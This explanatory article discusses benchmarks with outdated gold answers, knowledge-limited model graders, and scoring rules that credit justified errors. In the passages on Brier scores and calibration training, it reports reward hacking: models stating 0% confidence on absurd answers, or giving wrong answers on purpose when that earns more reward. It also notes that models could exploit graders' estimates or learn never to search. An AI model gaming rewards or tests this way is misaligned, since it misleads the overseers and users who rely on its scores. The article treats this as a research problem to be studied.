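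The 24.2% figure for Natural Questions seems too low. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer but not the gold answer on 24.1% of the questions, and the gold answer but not the current one on another 11.0%. The gold and current answers must differ in both cases, so at least 35% of the gold answers were outdated. A language model compared the answers in pairs, and inconsistent judgments could explain some of the gap. The study is good evidence that many time-sensitive gold answers were outdated, but the range of 24% to 64% is unreliable.

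### When a benchmark is refreshed

Updating the gold answers means that models that gave the current answer are marked correct, but models that gave the old answer are now marked wrong. Suppose a model whose training data end in 2022 says that China has the most people. The old SelfAware marks this correct and an updated version marks it wrong, though neither the model nor its evidence has changed.

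Jiang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The table gives the scores of four of their models on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions.

| Model | Score against the old gold answers | Score against current answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.7% | 59.6% |

Llama 3.1 falls from second place to last in this table, although its answers did not change. Someone comparing its old and new scores might think the model had got worse.

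The fall doesn't mean that Llama's outdated answers were justified, because some of the facts may have changed years before its training data ended in December 2023. To tell which answers were justified, a benchmark would have to store each old gold answer and the date it changed. A grader could then compare that date with the model's cutoff.

BoolQ also includes a passage with each question, and many of these passages are old. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.4 points higher against current answers than against the gold answers, but with it the model scored 14.9 points lower. Jiang and colleagues conclude that old passages make models more likely to give obsolete answers. That is a problem for users who want current facts, but the prompt contained only the question and the passage, with no date or hint that the passage might be old. Many people given this prompt would assume they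 should answer from the passage. Some of the obsolete answers may therefore have been reasonable, but BoolQ with updated answers would mark them wrong.

### Model graders with old knowledge

A language model that grades answers also has a knowledge cutoff. It might reject a gold answer about a recent event because the event is missing from its training data, or accept "Tokyo" because those data also end before the Paris Games. The second mistake would credit a justified wrong answer only by accident, since the grader would also accept a careless "Tokyo".

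The usual checks on model graders suggest that they are generally reliable, but don't show how they perform when their knowledge is out of date. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on only two. But SimpleQA's facts date from 2023 or earlier and do not change, so the grader would rarely have been out of date.

FreshQA gives a better test because its questions cover recent events. Its automatic grader was given a list of valid answers and agreed with human graders about 96% of the time in both grading modes. Adding search results did not improve agreement, which suggests the list was usually enough. But the test covered only 100 answers from 2023, half to questions with false premises. It also did not separate out the cases where what the grader had learned in training contradicted the list.

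The risk is greater when a model has to establish the facts itself, as in SAFE or in Jiang and colleagues' search for current answers. The grader then faces the same conflict between documents and memory as the models it grades. Jiang and colleagues extracted answers from the search results with GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the eight models they tested. It matched the current answers best on all five benchmarks. They take this as a sign that it had the most up-to-date knowledge, though its training data end in October 2023, two months before Llama 3.1's. It may instead have been a better model, or it may sometimes have filled in an answer from memory during the search and then given the same answer in the test.

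Researchers could easily test whether a grader's memory overrides the gold answer. They could choose facts that changed after the grader's cutoff, supply the new fact as the gold answer, and ask the grader to mark the old one. For comparison, they would also have it mark equally wrong answers about facts that had not changed. If it passed the outdated answers more often, its memory was overriding the gold answer. Until someone has tested a grader this way, its instructions should give the date of the question and require it to accept the gold answer even if that answer seems wrong.

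### Counting the justified errors

None of the benchmarks described here reports how many of the errors it marked were justified. Jiang and colleagues' "misleading rate" covers up-to-date answers that a benchmark wrongly marked as false, rather than justified errors.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed, for example because reputable sources disagree. This puts a rough limit on how many of a model's errors could be due to flawed questions. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions incorrectly in 2024, so even if it was marked wrong on every flawed question, those would make up only about one in 20 of its errors. For a model that answered 10% incorrectly, they could make up almost a third. Checking whether the remaining errors are really errors therefore matters more as models improve. The limit does not cover cases where the gold answer is right but the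 training data were misleading.

A proper count would need a study of individual answers:

1. Choose a model with public training data, such as OLMo.
2. Draw 500 wrong answers and 500 right ones from several benchmarks, including questions about changing facts and questions that come with documents.
3. Prepare an evidence record for each answer, with the dates on which any facts changed, and have two blind graders judge the answer separately.
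4. Report the share of wrong answers that were justified, separately for each benchmark and each cause, and the share of right answers that had no support.

If the graders found that 50 of the 500 wrong answers were justified, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about 2.6 percentage points. That would be precise enough to tell whether justified errors are rare or a regular part of a model's score. The researchers should not average the results across benchmarks, because the share would probably be low for SimpleQA and much higher for FreshQA. The FreshQA share would also rise as the model aged, so they should repeat that test a year later with the same model and updated gold answers.

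## Scoring rules that give credit for reasonable error

Suppose a user asks who chairs a company. The model can't search, and its training data ended a few years ago, when A was the chair, B was A's deputy and C was an ordinary board member. Allowing for the age of the data, the evidence makes it 90% likely that A is still the chair, 5% likely that B is, 2% likely that C is and 3% likely that someone else is. B has since taken over.

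Accuracy, the share of answers that match the gold answer, gives both "A" and "C" a zero. Yet a model that answers "A" has followed its evidence, though it should have hedged a little, while one that answers "C" has picked a name with almost no evidence for it.

Accuracy does separate the two models in the long run. On 100 questions like this, a model that always gives the best-supported name would get about 90 right, while one that always gives a name with 2% support would get about two. Accuracy therefore rewards the habit of following the evidence, but gives no credit for a reasonable error. Some alternative scoring rules only strengthen this reward, while others credit the error itself but need more information.

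### A penalty with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, what a wrong answer costs. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A benchmark that wants answers only above some confidence t should therefore set L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

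L = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for "A" | Average score for "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.96 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | −2.92 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −8.80 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −1.00 | −18.60 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), uses 3.

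At this threshold the model should answer "A", because that scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores 0. But A is no longer the chair, so the model loses 3 points, as it would for "C". The rule rewards following good evidence on average, but it gives no credit for the errors that sometimes result and penalises them more heavily than accuracy scoring does.

The rule is easy to apply because the grader needs a gold answer and a way to recognise an abstention, but no evidence record. Exams have long used this approach, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

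The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A benchmark that states its threshold can test the same model at several thresholds instead of settling on one for every use. A fixed deduction of one point for a wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience and GRACE, amounts to a threshold of 50%.

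They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. SimpleQA's questions allow few justified errors, so the low scores were probably due mostly to overconfidence rather than bad luck.

They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With a stated penalty of one point for a wrong answer, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

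Two smaller OpenAI models show the same problem. In the ordinary version of the test, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and mostly declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each right answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

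The rule does not reward hedging. If A is wrong, "Probably A" loses the same 3 points as "A". OpenAI's summary of Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper calls for partial credit for "appropriate expressions of uncertainty", but this rule gives partial credit only for abstaining. Users also rarely state a threshold, so a good score does not prove that a model will judge the stakes well in an ordinary conversation.

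### The Brier score

Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is and score that confidence. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. "A, 90%" scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 here because A is false. If A had still been the chair, the same answer would have scored (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

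If an answer has probability p of being true and the model states confidence q, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the answer is given the evidence. It can reduce the rest of the expected score to zero by stating q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds.

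| Model's answer | Loss if A is the chair | Loss if A is not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A, 100%" | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "A, 90%" | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| "A, 75%" | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| "A, 50%" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average loss of 0.09 is the lowest possible for the answer "A". On this one question, though, honestly reporting 90% gave a much higher loss than reporting 50% would have.

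The Brier score needs a gold answer and a numerical confidence. Asking for a number can produce odd replies, such as Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. Graders can treat a flat statement as 100% confidence and agree on numbers for words like "probably", but the score then depends partly on those choices.

It also doesn't reflect where the confidence came from. "C, 90%" loses 0.81 here, just like "A, 90%". The difference would appear only over many questions, where answers like "C, 90%" would lose about 0.79 on average and answers like "A, 90%" would lose 0.09.

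A worse problem is that a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Even "C, 2%" scores better than "A, 90%" both here and on average, losing only 0.0004 and about 0.02 respectively. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid it by giving one point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier score. The average reward becomes

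p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

A model now does best by giving the answer most likely to be true and stating its confidence honestly. On average, "A, 90%" scores 0.81 and "C, 2%" scores 0.0004.

Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty must not count for more than the point for correctness. If it counted three times as much and the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same flaw when added to a point for correctness, because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

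### Training with calibration rewards

Most reasoning models learn from a reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct. Damani and colleagues compared this reward with their combined reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn to be less confident when it was missing evidence.

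The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the average over six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right, so 0 is best.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
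| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the error halved but stayed large. Training on correctness alone made that error larger than it was before training.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a small model with stated thresholds. For each mathematics problem, they put a randomly chosen threshold in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. But the model's refusals barely depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when the threshold was zero.

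They then had the model state a confidence with every answer, and counted the answer as an abstention if that confidence was below the threshold t. To get a single reward for all thresholds, they rescaled the points to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, then averaged over every t from 0 to 1. With stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². This equals 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. The combined reward is therefore the model's average reward across users with every possible tolerance for error.

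This version worked better. The researchers compared each model's ratio of right to wrong answers when it could abstain with its ratio when it answered everything. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their 4-billion-parameter model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which it had not been trained on, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can be well calibrated even if it has little knowledge and is wrong most of the time.

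Other researchers have varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to different confidence values, and proves that a model does best by choosing the value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the reward of correctness minus Brier score and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. Tan and colleagues trained models with several rewards and found that some learned to give wrong answers on purpose when this earned a higher reward, but that models trained with rewards meeting the researchers' conditions did not.

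These results are encouraging for anyone who wants models to hedge reasonable answers properly, but the questions were mostly about mathematics, fixed facts and supplied paragraphs, where the right answer rarely changes. A model can learn from them how often it solves a problem or remembers a fact, without learning how often companies change their chairs. Training on facts that changed after the cutoff might teach this, but the developer would have to test the model on other facts, because it may only memorise the new answers. The HotpotQA experiment removed paragraphs rather than supplying false ones, so its results are weak evidence of how models handle misleading documents.

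A model can also have a low calibration error and still give worthless answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of zero. A developer should therefore report accuracy next to any measure of calibration.

### Regret

Regret is the difference between an answer's expected loss and that of the best answer the evidence allowed. It directly credits reasonable errors because it depends on what the evidence supported, not on what turned out to be true.

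Under the Brier score, a model that states confidence q in a claim with evidential probability p has an average loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The lowest possible loss for that claim is p(1 − p). Subtracting it leaves

regret = (q − p)²

A flat "A" has a regret of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, a flat "C" has a regret of (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96, and "A, 90%" has a regret of 0. This rule is the first so far to give the two wrong answers very different marks. Tan and colleagues derive the same quantity for the combined reward and call it the miscalibration penalty.

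The short formula judges only the confidence, so "C, 2%" also has no regret, even though A was a much better answer. To judge the choice of answer as well, a grader can use the combined reward. The best available answer was "A, 90%", which earns 0.9² on average, so the full formula is

regret = 0.9² − p² + (q − p)²

where p is the probability of the answer the model actually gave. The result is still 0.01 for a flat "A", but 0.81 for "C, 2%" and 1.77 for a flat "C".

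Regret is calculated without the gold answer. An unhedged "B" is true, but its probability on the evidence was only 5%, so its regret by the short formula is 0.90, nearly as bad as C's. This helps a developer who wants to find guesses, but it doesn't help a shareholder who only wants to know who the chair is.

The squared formula penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the evidence supports 90%, stating 99% and stating 81% both give a regret of 0.0081. Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that treat the two errors differently. With one that mixes the Brier and logarithmic scores, the regret would be 0.14 for 99% and only 0.03 for 81%. This would suit medical advice, where overconfidence usually does more harm than an unnecessary hedge.

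The main difficulty is that the grader has to estimate the evidential probability from the information in the evidence record. In one sense there is no such number to find. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer is either right or wrong once the model has given it, and any probability in between reflects somebody's limited information.

The rates of change used earlier for office-holders give such an estimate. Pham and Tran's calculation for conflicting sources also gives one if the user supplies a prior. For most other questions, the best source is probably a grader who reads the evidence record without seeing the gold answer and writes down a probability for each candidate answer.

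*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of having a model estimate whether its own answers are correct, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. These estimates improved when the researchers showed the model several of its own attempts before it judged one. In the second, the researchers trained the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly before it had proposed an answer.

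These predictions rose when the prompt contained a relevant source, as evidential probabilities should, but they were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues also note that the model may have learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it could answer itself.

Even a well-calibrated estimate of this kind would be circular. Suppose a model is wrongly 95% sure of C. If the grader uses the model's own figure as the evidential probability, the answer "C, 95%" has zero regret. A different model could estimate the probability from the evidence record, but it might have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

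Rough estimates are good enough for some purposes. Suppose three graders read the record and disagree.

| | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Regret of a flat "A" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Probability of C | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Regret of a flat "C" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

All three would find "C" far worse than "A". But their estimates for "A" differ by a factor of 16, so regret would be a poor way to rank two careful models. A benchmark that reports regret should give the range of estimates as well as the average.

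### Separate marks for truth and support

A grader can avoid choosing between truth and evidence by giving a mark for each. "A" is false but supported, "C" is false and unsupported, and "B" is true but unsupported. There is no formula to derive, because the truth mark is ordinary accuracy and the support mark is a judgement about the evidence record. If the benchmark has to record only yes or no for support, the condition is

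evidential probability ≥ the minimum for that wording

Graders have to set the minimum level of support in advance. If a flat statement needs 95% support, a flat "A" narrowly fails and gets the same support mark as "C", but if it needs 90%, the flat "A" passes. "Probably A" passes under any sensible minimum. A third mark, "supported but too confident", would describe the flat "A" better than a pass or a fail.

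This method takes more work than any rule that uses only the gold answer, because it also needs an evidence record and, ideally, another grader who can't see the gold answer. For a benchmark with thousands of questions, graders could check every answer for truth but only a random sample for evidential support. The sample should include true answers so that graders can identify those the evidence didn't support.

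Separate marks for correctness and justification are harder to misread than a single score, but a leaderboard ranks models in one order, so its makers would still have to decide how much credit a justified error earns. If it earns half a point, a model that gets 70 questions right and makes ten justified errors scores 75, the same as a model that gets 75 right and makes no justified errors. Whether those models are equally good depends on the user, so it is better to publish both marks and let readers apply their own weights. A reader applying a ban on negligent falsehoods, for instance, would fail only answers that are both wrong and unjustified.

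### Gold answers dated to the cutoff

For facts that change, a benchmark could compare each answer with what was true when the model's training data ended. A was the chair then, so "A" would score 1 and "C" would score 0. This credits the reasonable error without anyone having to estimate a probability. The rule is simply

score = 1 if the answer matches the gold answer at the model's cutoff, otherwise 0

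The benchmark needs to keep its old gold answers with their dates, and the grader needs the model's knowledge cutoff for that subject. This is practical for questions about office-holders and sports champions. It is harder for scientific questions, where opinion may shift over several years, and the method does not cover errors caused by a misleading document.

The rule's major weakness is that it rewards staying out of date. "B" would score 0 even though it is true today. In the Olympics example, a model that correctly worked out "Paris" would also score 0, while one that answered "Tokyo" would get full marks. A developer would gain nothing by training on newer data, because the gold answers would change to match the later cutoff. If her model tends to repeat old answers, she could even raise its score by declaring a cutoff earlier than the real one.

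Accepting either the old or the current answer removes the penalty for being up to date but does not reward it. Partial credit is better, and could give the current answer 1 point, the old answer half a point if the model dates it correctly, and any other answer 0. If A is the former chair, "A was the chair as of 2024" would then earn half a point, and "A" without a date would earn 0.

For many purposes it is enough to score the same answers twice, once against current gold answers and once against those from the model's cutoff. Suppose a model gets 70% on the first and 85% on the second. Then at least 15% of its answers were right at the cutoff but are wrong now. Newer data or a search tool would probably fix most of these. Answers that were wrong at both dates, at most 15% of the total, need a different explanation, such as poor recall or invention. Only the 70% should be the headline score,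 because users need answers that are correct now.

The table shows how each rule would score four replies to the question about the chair. A flat statement counts as 100% confidence. Lower is better in the regret rows because they show losses.

| Rule | "A" (false, well supported) | "C" (false, unsupported) | "B" (true, unsupported) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
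| Penalty at a 75% threshold | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret, confidence only | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Not defined |
| Regret, including choice of answer | 0.01 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Two marks | False, supported if 90% is enough | False, unsupported | True, unsupported | No answer to mark |
| Gold answer at the cutoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules that compare answers with current facts give "A" and "C" the same mark on this question, so the two models' scores can differ only on other questions.

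### When one event spoils many answers

That reliance is reasonable only if luck evens out. A model that answers 100 questions, each with 90% support, should get about 90 right. If the questions concern unrelated facts, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the score (its typical distance from 90) is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is 3.

But many questions can depend on the same event. An election can replace twenty ministers in a day, a retraction can undermine the answer to every question that draws on the paper, and *Dobbs* changed the answers to many questions about American abortion law. In the next table, all the answers in a group are right or wrong together.

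| How the 100 answers are linked | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring 80 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated facts | 90 | 3 | About 0.2% |
| 10 groups of ten | 90 | 9.5 | About 26% |
| One group | 90 | 30 | 10% |

With ten groups, the benchmark is only as informative as ten unrelated questions. A careful model has about a one in four chance of scoring low enough to look overconfident. Penalties for wrong answers make scores vary more. At a threshold of 75%, the model would average 60 points out of 100, but if all the answers depended on one event, it would score either 100 or −300.

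The Brier score has the same problem. If a model is 90% confident that each of twenty ministers is still in office, and an election has replaced them all, its average loss is 0.81 instead of the expected 0.09. All twenty errors come from one reasonable assumption, that the government had not changed, but a reader might conclude from the score that the model's stated confidence is meaningless.

A benchmark's makers can reduce this by recording which questions depend on the same event or source, limiting the number from each group, and counting each group once when they calculate the margin of error. Pham and Tran similarly keep all versions of a question together when they calculate their margins of error, which they do by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the results and seeing how much the score varies.

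This gives a realistic margin of error, but it doesn't show whether a particular score was unlucky. Comparing models on the same questions helps if their training data ended at about the same time, because the election will have lowered all their scores. If one model's data ended just before the election and another's just after, the second will score much higher for a reason that has little to do with how well either model weighs evidence.

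An election doesn't change regret or support marks, because they depend on what the evidence supported beforehand. But the marks can still share errors that come from the grader. If she thinks ministers change jobs half as often as they do, she will misjudge all twenty answers in the same direction.

### Whether excusing errors discourages searching

A rule that credits reasonable error can also teach a model to avoid evidence. Suppose the model from the example now has a search tool and loses 0.05 points per search for the time it takes. If it answers "A, 90%" without searching, its answer fits what it has read, so its regret is zero. If it searches and finds that B is the chair, it can answer "B" with near certainty. Its regret is again zero, but it loses 0.05 points. Training on this rule would therefore favour a model that never searches.

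Truth-based rewards don't have this problem. At a threshold of 75%, answering "A" without searching scores 0.6 on average. If a search would settle the matter, answering after it scores 1, so searching adds 0.4, before accounting for the time and compute it uses. For a fact the model is 99.9% sure of, searching would add only 0.004, so it wouldn't be worthwhile.

The natural reply is to count evidence the model could easily get, as the standard suggested earlier for search tools does. Suppose again that a search would settle who the chair is. In 90% of such cases it would confirm A, and the answer "A, 90%" would have a regret of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. In the other 10% it would show that A had left, and the regret would be (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average regret is 0.09, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for searching, so the model should search. If it were 99% sure, the average would be about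 0.01, and it should answer from memory. Under this rule, the model should search whenever it is less than about 95% sure, which seems sensible.

The reply works, but it removes most of the difference between the two kinds of grading. The average regret of 0.09 equals the Brier score's average loss because, when a search reveals the truth, grading by reachable evidence is the same as grading by truth. The rules differ only when an easy search would find nothing or something false, and those are the errors that are reasonable to excuse in a model with a search tool.

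The reply also depends on deciding fairly what was easy to find. Someone who knows the answer will search for "B appointed chair" and find it at once. The test search should use only the words of the user's question and the same tool the model had. The person or program that runs it should not know the gold answer, and the benchmark should save the results.

A developer could still avoid a penalty for wrong answers by giving the model a poor search tool or none at all. The model's errors would then be reasonable, but the product would be worse. Reports should therefore always show a model's regret or support scores beside the whole product's accuracy on current facts.

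Scoring rules still need to penalize wrong answers when a model can search. Kalai and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails to find a clear answer.

### Choosing a rule

For training, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score is the best supported. It needs no evidence record, encourages searching, and teaches a model to state a reasonable answer with suitable doubt. It penalises justified errors, but following the evidence still earns more reward on average, provided the training questions don't all depend on a few events. If a developer knows that the evidence could not lead to the gold answer, she can leave the question out of training instead of rewarding the wrong answer.

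Regret and support marks are better suited to examining a model after training than to training it. They show why the model went wrong, but they depend on human estimates that a model could learn to exploit.

| Purpose | Rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model to rely on | Penalty with a threshold that fits the cost of an error | Current gold answers and instructions that state the penalty | A justified error costs as much as an invented one |
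| Checking a model's stated confidence | Brier score, reported with accuracy | Gold answers and a numerical confidence | One event can make good estimates look bad |
| Training a model | Correctness minus Brier score, with the Brier part weighted no more than correctness | Gold answers, a numerical confidence and varied questions | Calibration may not carry over to facts that change |
| Finding out what to repair | Separate marks for truth and support | Gold answers, evidence records and blind graders | Slow, and gives no single ranking |
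| Studying how well a model weighs evidence | Regret, including the choice of answer | An evidential probability for each answer | Depends on somebody's estimate |
| Separating old data from other faults | Scores against both current gold answers and those at the cutoff | Dated answers and a reliable cutoff | Rewards staying out of date if used alone |
| Judging a model that can search | Regret or support marks that count easily found evidence, beside the product's accuracy | Saved results from a fair test search | Somebody has to decide what was easy to find |
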